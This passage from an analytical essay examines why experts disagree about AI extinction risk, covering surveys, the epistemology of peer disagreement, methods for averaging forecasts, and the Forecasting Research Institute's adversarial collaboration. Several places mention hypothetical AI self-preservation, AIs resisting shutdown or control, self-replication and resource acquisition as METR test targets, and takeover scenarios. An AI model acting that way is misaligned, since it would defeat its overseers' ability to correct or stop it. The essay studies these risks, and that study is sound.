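The three groups nearly agree about whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. They disagree much more about whether people could stop these AIs, and about whether present methods will ever produce them. A researcher who expects present methods to fail could accept much of the theory about dangerous AI and still see no urgent problem.

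However, the first column is based on answers from only seven or eight people. Field's occupation percentages are consistent with 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had been on the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also supported Field's survey, so their answers may reflect that programme more than the views of alignment researchers in general.

### What familiarity shows

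Field also asked participants how well they knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same things along the way. Sixty-three percent of participants, and 70 percent of academics, had never heard of it or had heard the term but knew nothing more. Field's abstract says only 21 percent had heard of it, but that was the share who knew it well or fairly well.

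A third of participants knew little or nothing about the alignment problem, and 58 percent knew little or nothing about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

These gaps may matter less than they seem. Forty-one percent of participants also knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool in machine learning, but nobody would conclude that they were unfit to judge machine learning, since researchers specialise. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, though most participants did not know the term for the theory that predicts this.

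Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one. Squared, that means familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Field concludes that familiarity and concern are strongly correlated, which overstates the result.

The gap was larger for the term "scalable oversight". Of the participants who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But only about 26 people knew the term that well, so the 15 percent is about four people. The eight safety researchers might account for some of the gap, since their average of 1.3 means that none of them agreed. If all eight were among the 26, removing them would leave four out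 of 18, or 22 percent. That is still well below 41 percent, so they probably do not explain the whole gap.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. But concern might come first, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. A survey would probably find that people who know a lot about immunology trust vaccines more than most people do, and that people who know a lot about astrology likewise put more trust in horoscopes. The trust in vaccines comes largely from knowing immunology, while the trust in horoscopes is probably higher mainly because believers are the ones who study astrology.

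In a small experiment within Field's survey, each participant rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology, including an excerpt from Russell on alignment that readers found the most convincing. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance.

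Russell's excerpt had no clear effect, which suggests that people aren't sceptical only because they haven't heard the arguments. This is weak evidence, because the excerpt took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 for each text. A year of study might change minds that a short excerpt cannot. The AI Impacts survey also suggests that any effect of knowing the arguments is modest, because researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else.

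A better experiment would offer a course on alignment to randomly chosen machine-learning students and compare their opinions with other students' a year later. Even that would show only whether the course persuades people, and a course taught by a skeptic such as Thorstad might persuade them of the opposite.

Some of the sceptics in Field's survey had objections that more reading would not remove. One complained that extending past trends in computing would eventually imply transistors smaller than physics allows, which is close to one of Thorstad's arguments. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. Each side therefore has a little evidence for accusing the other of ignorance.

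### How an outsider can choose

Most people have no time to become experts themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how they could reasonably trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. None of Goldman's examples is about AI, but each kind of evidence applies to it.

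Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. On this definition, LeCun and Yampolskiy cannot both be experts on extinction from AI, because at least one of them is badly wrong. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert need only know the evidence and what others make of it. Both probably qualify in that sense, so calling them experts does not help anyone choose between them.

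An outsider listening to two experts argue often cannot check their claims. Goldman suggests watching how they argue. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. A quick and polished answer is much weaker evidence, because it may only show practice at debating. In the AI dispute, both sides have answered each other at length, so this test does not clearly favor either.

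Outsiders can, however, check more of this dispute than they could of an argument in particle physics. They need no technical background to notice that a chain of five likely steps can be unlikely as a whole, or that someone chose a comparison because it supported their conclusion. They will need help where the argument depends on how AI models are trained.

Counting the experts on each side is easier but can badly mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru does. Once you know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers share it gives you no more evidence. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree if the first were wrong.

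Suppose you think a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9, and each expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it isn't. One warning raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 percent. Ten warnings from experts who investigated separately would raise them to 1,024 to 9, or 99 percent. If nine of the ten experts were only repeating the first, the chance would still be 18 percent.

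Real experts are only partly independent of one another. The leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security had received some of the same memos, so their answers did not come from 59 separate investigations. Sceptics also read and repeat one another. Goldman notes that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently, but an outsider will rarely know whether that is true.

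Qualifications also reflect agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what they consider important. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have Turing Awards, which are excellent evidence that they understand neural networks but can't help anyone choose between their views on AGI risk. A position at an alignment institute shows that other alignment researchers respect someone's work, but a doubter may ask whether the whole field has exaggerated the problem.

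### Who gains from being believed

Goldman thinks an outsider with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead people over one who does. Interests can distort experts' sincere opinions as well as lead them to lie. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

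Every side in the AI dispute has interests at stake. Companies that sell AI, and employees who own shares in them, have an obvious reason to play down the danger. But a company might also gain from talking about danger if doing so makes its product sound powerful or leads to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Safety researchers need funders who take the risk seriously, and MIRI would lose much of its purpose if the risk turned out to be negligible. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a newsletter and a reputation for debunking exaggerated claims.

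Social pressure may matter as much as money. A person whose friends all work on AI safety might find it awkward to say there is nothing to worry about, as might an engineer whose friends are all building AI to suggest that their work could kill everyone.

It is hard to tell how much such pressures change anyone's estimate, because people also choose jobs and friends that fit their beliefs. Yudkowsky's worry and LeCun's optimism, for example, may not come from the people around them.

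Statements that go against a person's interests deserve some extra weight. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to criticise AI companies, and Hubinger backed the criticism while still working there. Their choices are evidence that they were sincere, but a sincere person can still have no reliable way of estimating the risk.

Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, since asking more of its members will not reveal them. Researchers might exaggerate their findings to win funding, or overlook evidence because people with a different outlook never joined the field. Alignment research mostly attracts people who already think that AI could be dangerous, and companies building AI mostly attract people who think it will do good. An outsider who consulted only one of these groups would overestimate how much experts agree.

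Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2001, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people who know no astronomy have a good reason to believe the next one.

It is easier to check predictions about what AI will be able to do next year than predictions of extinction, so a forecaster's track record helps in judging extinction forecasts only if skill at more ordinary questions carries over to them.

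### When equals disagree

Experts also have to decide how much weight to give one another's judgment. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun cannot easily dismiss each other as ignorant. Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" on a question if they are equally likely to answer it correctly.

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) starts from the fact that everyone has limited evidence and sometimes misjudges it. Christensen argues that we should often become much less confident in our conclusion when other competent people with roughly the same evidence reach a different one.

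*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends a stronger principle, the equal-weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you watch a close horse race with a friend whom you have always considered just as good at judging races. You think Horse A won, and your friend thinks Horse B did. On the equal-weight view, you should think your friend is as likely to be right as you are, even if having seen the finish yourself seems to justify being 70 percent sure that you are right.

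But suppose you did this for a hundred races on which the two of you disagreed. You would have to conclude that your friend had made about 70 of the mistakes and that you were therefore the better judge, without having looked up any of the results. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should be only 50 percent sure that you are right.

The equal-weight view seems to require people to give up almost every controversial opinion, because someone equally clever usually disagrees. Elga replies that people on opposite sides of a controversy rarely consider each other peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, whether humans have souls, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is probably wrong about it, because she thinks Beth has been wrong about so many related questions.

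Field's clusters suggest that the AI dispute has the same structure. A researcher who expects AIs to resist human control will think LeCun is wrong about AIs' goals and the off switch as well as about extinction. This may let experts stay confident when they disagree, but it doesn't help anyone else decide whom to believe, because LeCun can dismiss the researcher by the same reasoning and at least one of them is mistaken.

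Thomas Kelly rejects the equal-weight view because it seems to make the original evidence irrelevant. In an example from his *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, two people study the same evidence for a claim, and the first becomes 80 percent confident and the second 20 percent. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50. But if the evidence supports 20 percent, the second person has judged it well and the first badly, and Kelly sees no reason why both should move equally far.

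The problem is worse when people make similar mistakes. Suppose the evidence supports 30 percent, but one person says 70 and the other 90. If they follow the equal-weight view, they will both move to 80 percent, and the view implies that they are now reasonable, though neither was before. Two alarmed AI researchers, or two complacent ones, could talk themselves into unjustified confidence this way.

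Kelly treats other people's opinions as evidence to weigh alongside the original evidence, and neither replaces the other. He imagines a mathematician who discovers a correct proof and shows it to several colleagues, who each independently decide that it is wrong. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is sound, because so many competent people are unlikely to make the same mistake.

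Kelly is right that the evidence about AI still matters after experts have given their opinions. But his view is hard to apply in practice, because LeCun and Yudkowsky would each say that he had judged the evidence correctly. The evidence about superintelligence is so incomplete and hard to interpret that even someone who has judged it well has little way of knowing that. Hinton and LeCun therefore have more reason to doubt themselves than two mathematicians who can check a proof line by line.

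### What splitting the difference means

Kelly accepts that a person who knows only the two opinions can reasonably split the difference, and many newspaper readers are in roughly that position. If the experts say 80 and 20 percent, the answer is obviously 50, but it isn't obvious how to split the difference between small probabilities.

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is:

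(0.12 + 20) / 2 = 10.06 percent

Another method averages the odds. A probability of 0.12 percent is odds of about 0.0012 to 1, and 20 percent is odds of 0.25 to 1. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 1.7 percent. Both methods treat the two experts equally, but one result is six times the other. The gap can be much larger or disappear.

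| The two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 99.9% and 0.01% | 50% | 24% |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% and one in a million | 10% | 0.05% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the experts is right and you have no idea which. The risk then has a 50 percent chance of being 20 percent and a 50 percent chance of being 0.12 percent, which averages to about 10 percent. The low estimate hardly affects this result, which would still be about 10 percent if the sceptic had said one in a million.

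The geometric mean makes more sense if you think both experts have partly misjudged the evidence, in opposite directions. It changes both experts' odds, the quantity that Bayes' rule updates, by the same factor, which is about 14 if they meet at 1.7 percent. To reach 10 percent, the sceptic would have to multiply their odds by 93, while the worried expert would only have to divide theirs by 2.2. But the geometric mean gives great influence to anyone who claims to be almost certain. A sceptic who says one in a million lowers the answer to 0.05 percent, even if that number is only a careless way of saying "very unlikely".

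Someone who trusts the sceptic more could give the sceptic's estimate three times the weight of the other. The arithmetic mean would then fall from 10 percent to 5.1 percent, and the geometric mean from 1.7 percent to 0.45 percent. The choice of method still makes more difference than the choice of whom to trust. If a pause on AI is worthwhile only when the risk is above 4 percent, a government using the arithmetic mean would impose one and a government using the geometric mean of the odds would not, even if both gave the same weights to the same two experts.

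## What happened when the two sides argued it out

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had two groups argue about AI risk for eight weeks. If they had reached agreement, nobody would have to choose a way of averaging their estimates, but they finished almost as far apart as they began. Their median estimates were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The institute organised the argument because a much larger one, a year earlier, had also changed few minds.

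### The 2022 tournament

The larger debate was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom worked on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Everyone first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning, and its members could revise their forecasts once more.

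The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon have answers and used reciprocal scoring for longer-term questions. They also rewarded people for writing reasons that persuaded others.

The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction by nuclear or biological weapons, but the gap was widest for AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, even though the two often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

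Readers offered explanations for the results. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI, and doubted that they could absorb them in two months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said that comments and messages dwindled over the months. If they were right, a few well-prepared people with more time might do better.

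### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10 percent. Their search for the concerned group started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

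The two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls. A moderator led about 35 of the calls, each an hour long, and a few other calls had no moderator. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the sceptics also questioned outside specialists, including one from Google DeepMind.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, narrowly defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which people lived comfortably under machines they could never overrule would not count.

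| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so as a group they showed no clear increase in concern. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. However, three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent. Another participant went from 65 to 55 percent after deciding that AI might take over without killing everyone straight away, which would still be a bad outcome.

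The medians also make the two camps look further apart than they were. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2 percent, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4 percent.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the disagreement, the simplest being that the two sides had not understood each other's arguments. At the end of the project they asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. For the sceptics, both groups listed the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing every last person is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theory. For the concerned group, they listed the arguments that alignment is difficult, that progress is fast, and that companies have reasons to be careless.

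A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The omission may matter because that argument is the reverse of the sceptics' own favourite. The sceptics also attributed to the concerned group a point it seldom made, that a danger this large deserves caution even if it is unlikely.

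Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that the two sides did not misunderstand each other "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, a person can repeat an argument without seeing its force, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would have participants write out their opponents' case and check whether judges could tell it from one the opponents wrote.

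### What an answer is worth

The two sides might also disagree about the year 2100 because they expect different things by 2030. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four more.

For each crux, participants said how likely the event was and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the next step with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does, her estimate will rise to 28 percent. Nobody needs to ask what she will think if it doesn't, because only one answer is consistent with the others:

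20 = (0.35 × 28) + (0.65 × 15.7)

Alice's estimate must fall to 15.7 percent because people cannot expect new information to move their estimates up or down on average. If she expected the answer to raise her estimate, she would already have a good reason to raise it today. She can expect to be more worried if the event happens and less worried if it doesn't, but the two changes have to balance when she weights each by its probability.

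The rule limits how open-minded the sceptics could claim to be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher, because a tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. So a sceptic can say that strong evidence would be convincing, but not that it will probably turn up.

*Value of information* measures how much an answer would help a forecaster, on average, before anyone knows what the answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it with the logarithmic score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. By her own probabilities, Alice now expects to score:

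(0.2 × ln 0.2) + (0.8 × ln 0.8) = −0.500

The same sum gives −0.593 if she moves to 28 percent and −0.435 if she moves to 15.7. Before she knows which it will be, she expects the average:

(0.35 × −0.593) + (0.65 × −0.435) = −0.490

So the answer is worth 0.010 to her. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would raise her expected score from −0.500 to zero. The answer is therefore worth about 2 percent as much as certainty, and this small share is typical of the concerned group's best questions.

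A dramatic event can have no value of information, meaning that learning whether it happened would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data set, a sceptic under the alias Eve gave a 15 percent chance that AI would be behind most of the decade's costliest cyberattacks and that some breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent whether or not this happened. Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release.

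### The question that would narrow the gap most

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, or a group with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Recent systems already provide relevant evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues examined all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. On this question, the median pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

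| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Finding these abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would come closer only if METR found nothing. Taking 22.2 percent as a compromise between their two forecasts of what METR will find, the gap they should expect is:

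(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) = 21.7 points

That is one point less than today's gap, a reduction of a little under 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and calculate a reduction of 5.35 percent.

Even this small narrowing depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is used. Under Yael's forecast of 31.5 percent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points because Yael, like Alice, cannot expect to become less worried. Under Blake's forecast of 15 percent, it falls to 20.9 points. The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks Yael overestimates the chance that METR will find these abilities.

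The same question would settle more of the disagreement between other pairs, such as 23 percent for a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. The organisers did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their views more than a single surprise would. But if ten unrelated questions each settled 5 percent of the remaining disagreement, 60 percent of the original disagreement would still be left.

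Better questions may exist. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute drew questions from structured interviews with experts. These were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, though the comparison used estimates from only eight superforecasters.

It is also unclear how well people can predict their own reactions. One question described two AI disasters, the second about ten times as bad as the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate to 37 percent. After an hour on a similar question, participants gave a median answer of 17 percent, lower than most of their starting estimates, and answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them when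 governments began to take an interest.

### Agreement about the longer run

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought powerful AI would almost certainly arrive this century. The organisers defined this as AI that outperforms people at thinking in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They also asked about severe harm, which they defined as extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

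| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm at any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30 percent because each figure is a separate median.)

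Much of the dispute is about speed. The sceptics expected a long delay between AI that can do most mental work and AI that runs the world. They thought many important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might decide not to use the most powerful systems at all. The sceptics gave that last outcome a 20 percent chance, while the concerned group gave it 4 percent.

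The similar long-run forecasts do not mean that the two groups agree about extinction and differ only over the date. Severe harm includes much that people could recover from, and the sceptics gave more weight than the concerned group to some of it, such as misuse of AI that makes life miserable. The sceptics put the chance that AI deliberately wipes out humanity by 2100 at 0.02 percent, and the concerned group put it at 12 percent. A forecast about the year 3023 is also a pure hunch, so the closeness of 30 and 40 percent should not count for much.

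People who agree that an event is coming may still disagree about what it would mean. The organisers asked about the possibility that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe if that happened, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

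The remaining gap between the two sides' estimates may not matter for some decisions. Several sceptics described their own estimates as worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that AI kills most of humanity, since both were "too damn high". That reasoning works for precautions that require little sacrifice, but the two sides would still disagree about a pause that required a lot.

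### Two ways of reasoning

Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups disagree about something deeper than AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they differed over which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely alongside machines much cleverer than they are.

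A participant called Teshi explained that sceptics treat survival as the default and multiply the chances of everything that would have to go wrong, while concerned people treat extinction as the default and multiply the chances of everything that would have to go right. Harms and Bentham's Bulldog reached the same impasse when they debated Yudkowsky and Soares's book without a moderator.

The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. One crux was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. Both groups gave this a 5 percent chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 percent to 2 percent, while the median sceptic's estimate would stay the same. The difference is suggestive, but the concerned side was to choose the judges, and a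 sceptic who already puts the risk at 0.1 percent has less reason to care about a solution.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One wrote that it is a real difference in outlook only if concerned people also trust long arguments about other subjects, and that otherwise it looks like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't support the prediction. That explains why the concerned group relies on theory, but a third reader answered that it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. This reader took the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that the arguments are weak. That inference depends on whether the forecasters' skill carries over to this question.

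### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of the dispute without bringing anyone together. It used AI models to analyze what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models listed the premises behind each opinion, including some the speaker had left unsaid, and sorted them into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the latest version covers episodes up to March 2026.

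The models then compared each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs. The models looked for the root disagreements in each of these pairs, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
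|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causes and predictions. The rest of their disagreements were about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who never appeared on the programme together, are one example of how guests disagreed. LeCun expected defences to keep pace with threats, so that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually and whether people could recover from a failure.

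The small share of disagreements attributed to values is believable, partly because the same method put that share at a third in conversations about AI companions. Hardly anyone is in favour of extinction, so differences in values explain little of a debate about whether it will happen. They would probably matter more if guests had to say how much risk they would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer.

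The method has weaknesses too. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This shows that the models can extract arguments accurately, but finding the exact point where two arguments diverge is harder. Also, one host chose the guests, and anyone who offers several conclusions about extinction enters the comparison several times.

Koçak and colleagues say that the adversarial collaboration also found that causal beliefs and forecasts drive the dispute. This is broadly right, but it leaves out the disagreement about how far to trust a long argument, which fits none of their five kinds of premise. They also suggest that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements, though Blake and Yael had trouble finding a test that would.

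### An audience at Harvard

People who have not yet taken a side may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

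About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
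|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The people who knew least changed their estimates most, and their confidence also rose most. The table fits the adversarial collaboration quite well, because an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it, and the collaboration's 22 participants in 2023 had heard these arguments many times. The ten self-described experts are too few to show anything, since the 20 percent who lowered their estimates were only two people.

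The audience was not typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and half of them put the risk at around 50 percent or more before Soares spoke. Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey had put it at 5 percent or less, though their question didn't include the condition that companies proceed unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who gave the talk and also helped report the results. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same 15 newcomers the other way, but nobody surveyed a similar audience that heard a different talk. Nor did anyone survey these listeners again a month later.

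### Why argument moved so few people

Scholars with rival theories fairly often fail to converge when they work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent of those who had tried such a collaboration reported a change in someone's beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. But those collaborations usually produce new data, while the 22 people arguing about AI mostly exchanged old arguments.

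In theory, argument alone should still have been enough to settle the disagreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that two perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and each knows what the other now believes and that the other is rational. The usual way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that people start from the same probabilities.

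Different starting points would explain a good deal. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two people read in the same way multiplies their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. At the end of the project the concerned group's median odds were about 210 times the sceptics'. Suppose both sides then saw evidence ten times likelier if a catastrophe was coming. The sceptics would go from 0.12 to 1.2 percent and the concerned group from 20 to 71, and the odds would still differ 210 times over. (At the start of the project the ratio was about 330, so by this measure the groups did come somewhat closer.)

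This account is probably correct, but it doesn't explain where the starting points came from. The best candidate is a preference for theory or for precedent. Someone who reasons from the slow pace of past change starts with a low estimate, while someone who reasons from the fate of less intelligent species starts with a high one. Experience of AI might then change either estimate, but participants gained very little of it in eight weeks of conversation. The one participant who reported learning a relevant historical fact, that our ancestors had been less deadly to other human species than the participant thought, went from 22.9 to 17.5 percent.

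As a group, the sceptics would become ten times more worried if METR found the abilities it looks for, but some would barely change their estimates. Blake's would rise from 0.20 to 0.22 percent and Flint's from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. The common description of the sceptics as people waiting for a demonstration is therefore only partly true.

Eleven people on each side were too few to rank the questions reliably, and when Rosenberg and colleagues redrew their samples at random, most of the sceptics' ranking turned out to be noise. But the small sample doesn't explain why the two sides failed to converge, since a group of 169 people had also failed to converge a year earlier. The organisers picked the participants because they disagreed, so this small group may still have been unusually hard to persuade.

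Group loyalty is the hardest explanation to test. The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would, by 2030, put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median estimate in the concerned group would fall to 6 percent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Its answer would probably widen the gap between Riley, whose estimate was 30 percent, and a sceptic called Claire, whose estimate was one in a billion, because Riley would go up to 34 percent if the researchers did not change their minds.

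That could be loyalty, or it could be sensible, because if people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is likelier, but their data cannot separate the two. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same new argument, telling half of each group that it came from a superforecaster and the other half that it came from an alignment researcher, and seeing whether the attribution made any difference.

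## Whether past forecasting success shows whom to trust

A record of past forecasts might show which side is right about AI, which eight weeks of argument did not. If one side has predicted the last few years of AI much better than the other, it seems sensible to trust that side about the rest of the century too. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to test this idea, by asking the same people about the next few years and about extinction by 2100. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute also plans to identify the most accurate members of its current panel "to see what they believe about other topics".

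### Where the hope comes from

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this made Tetlock wonder what "expert" meant. He began to collect experts' predictions and wait for the outcomes.

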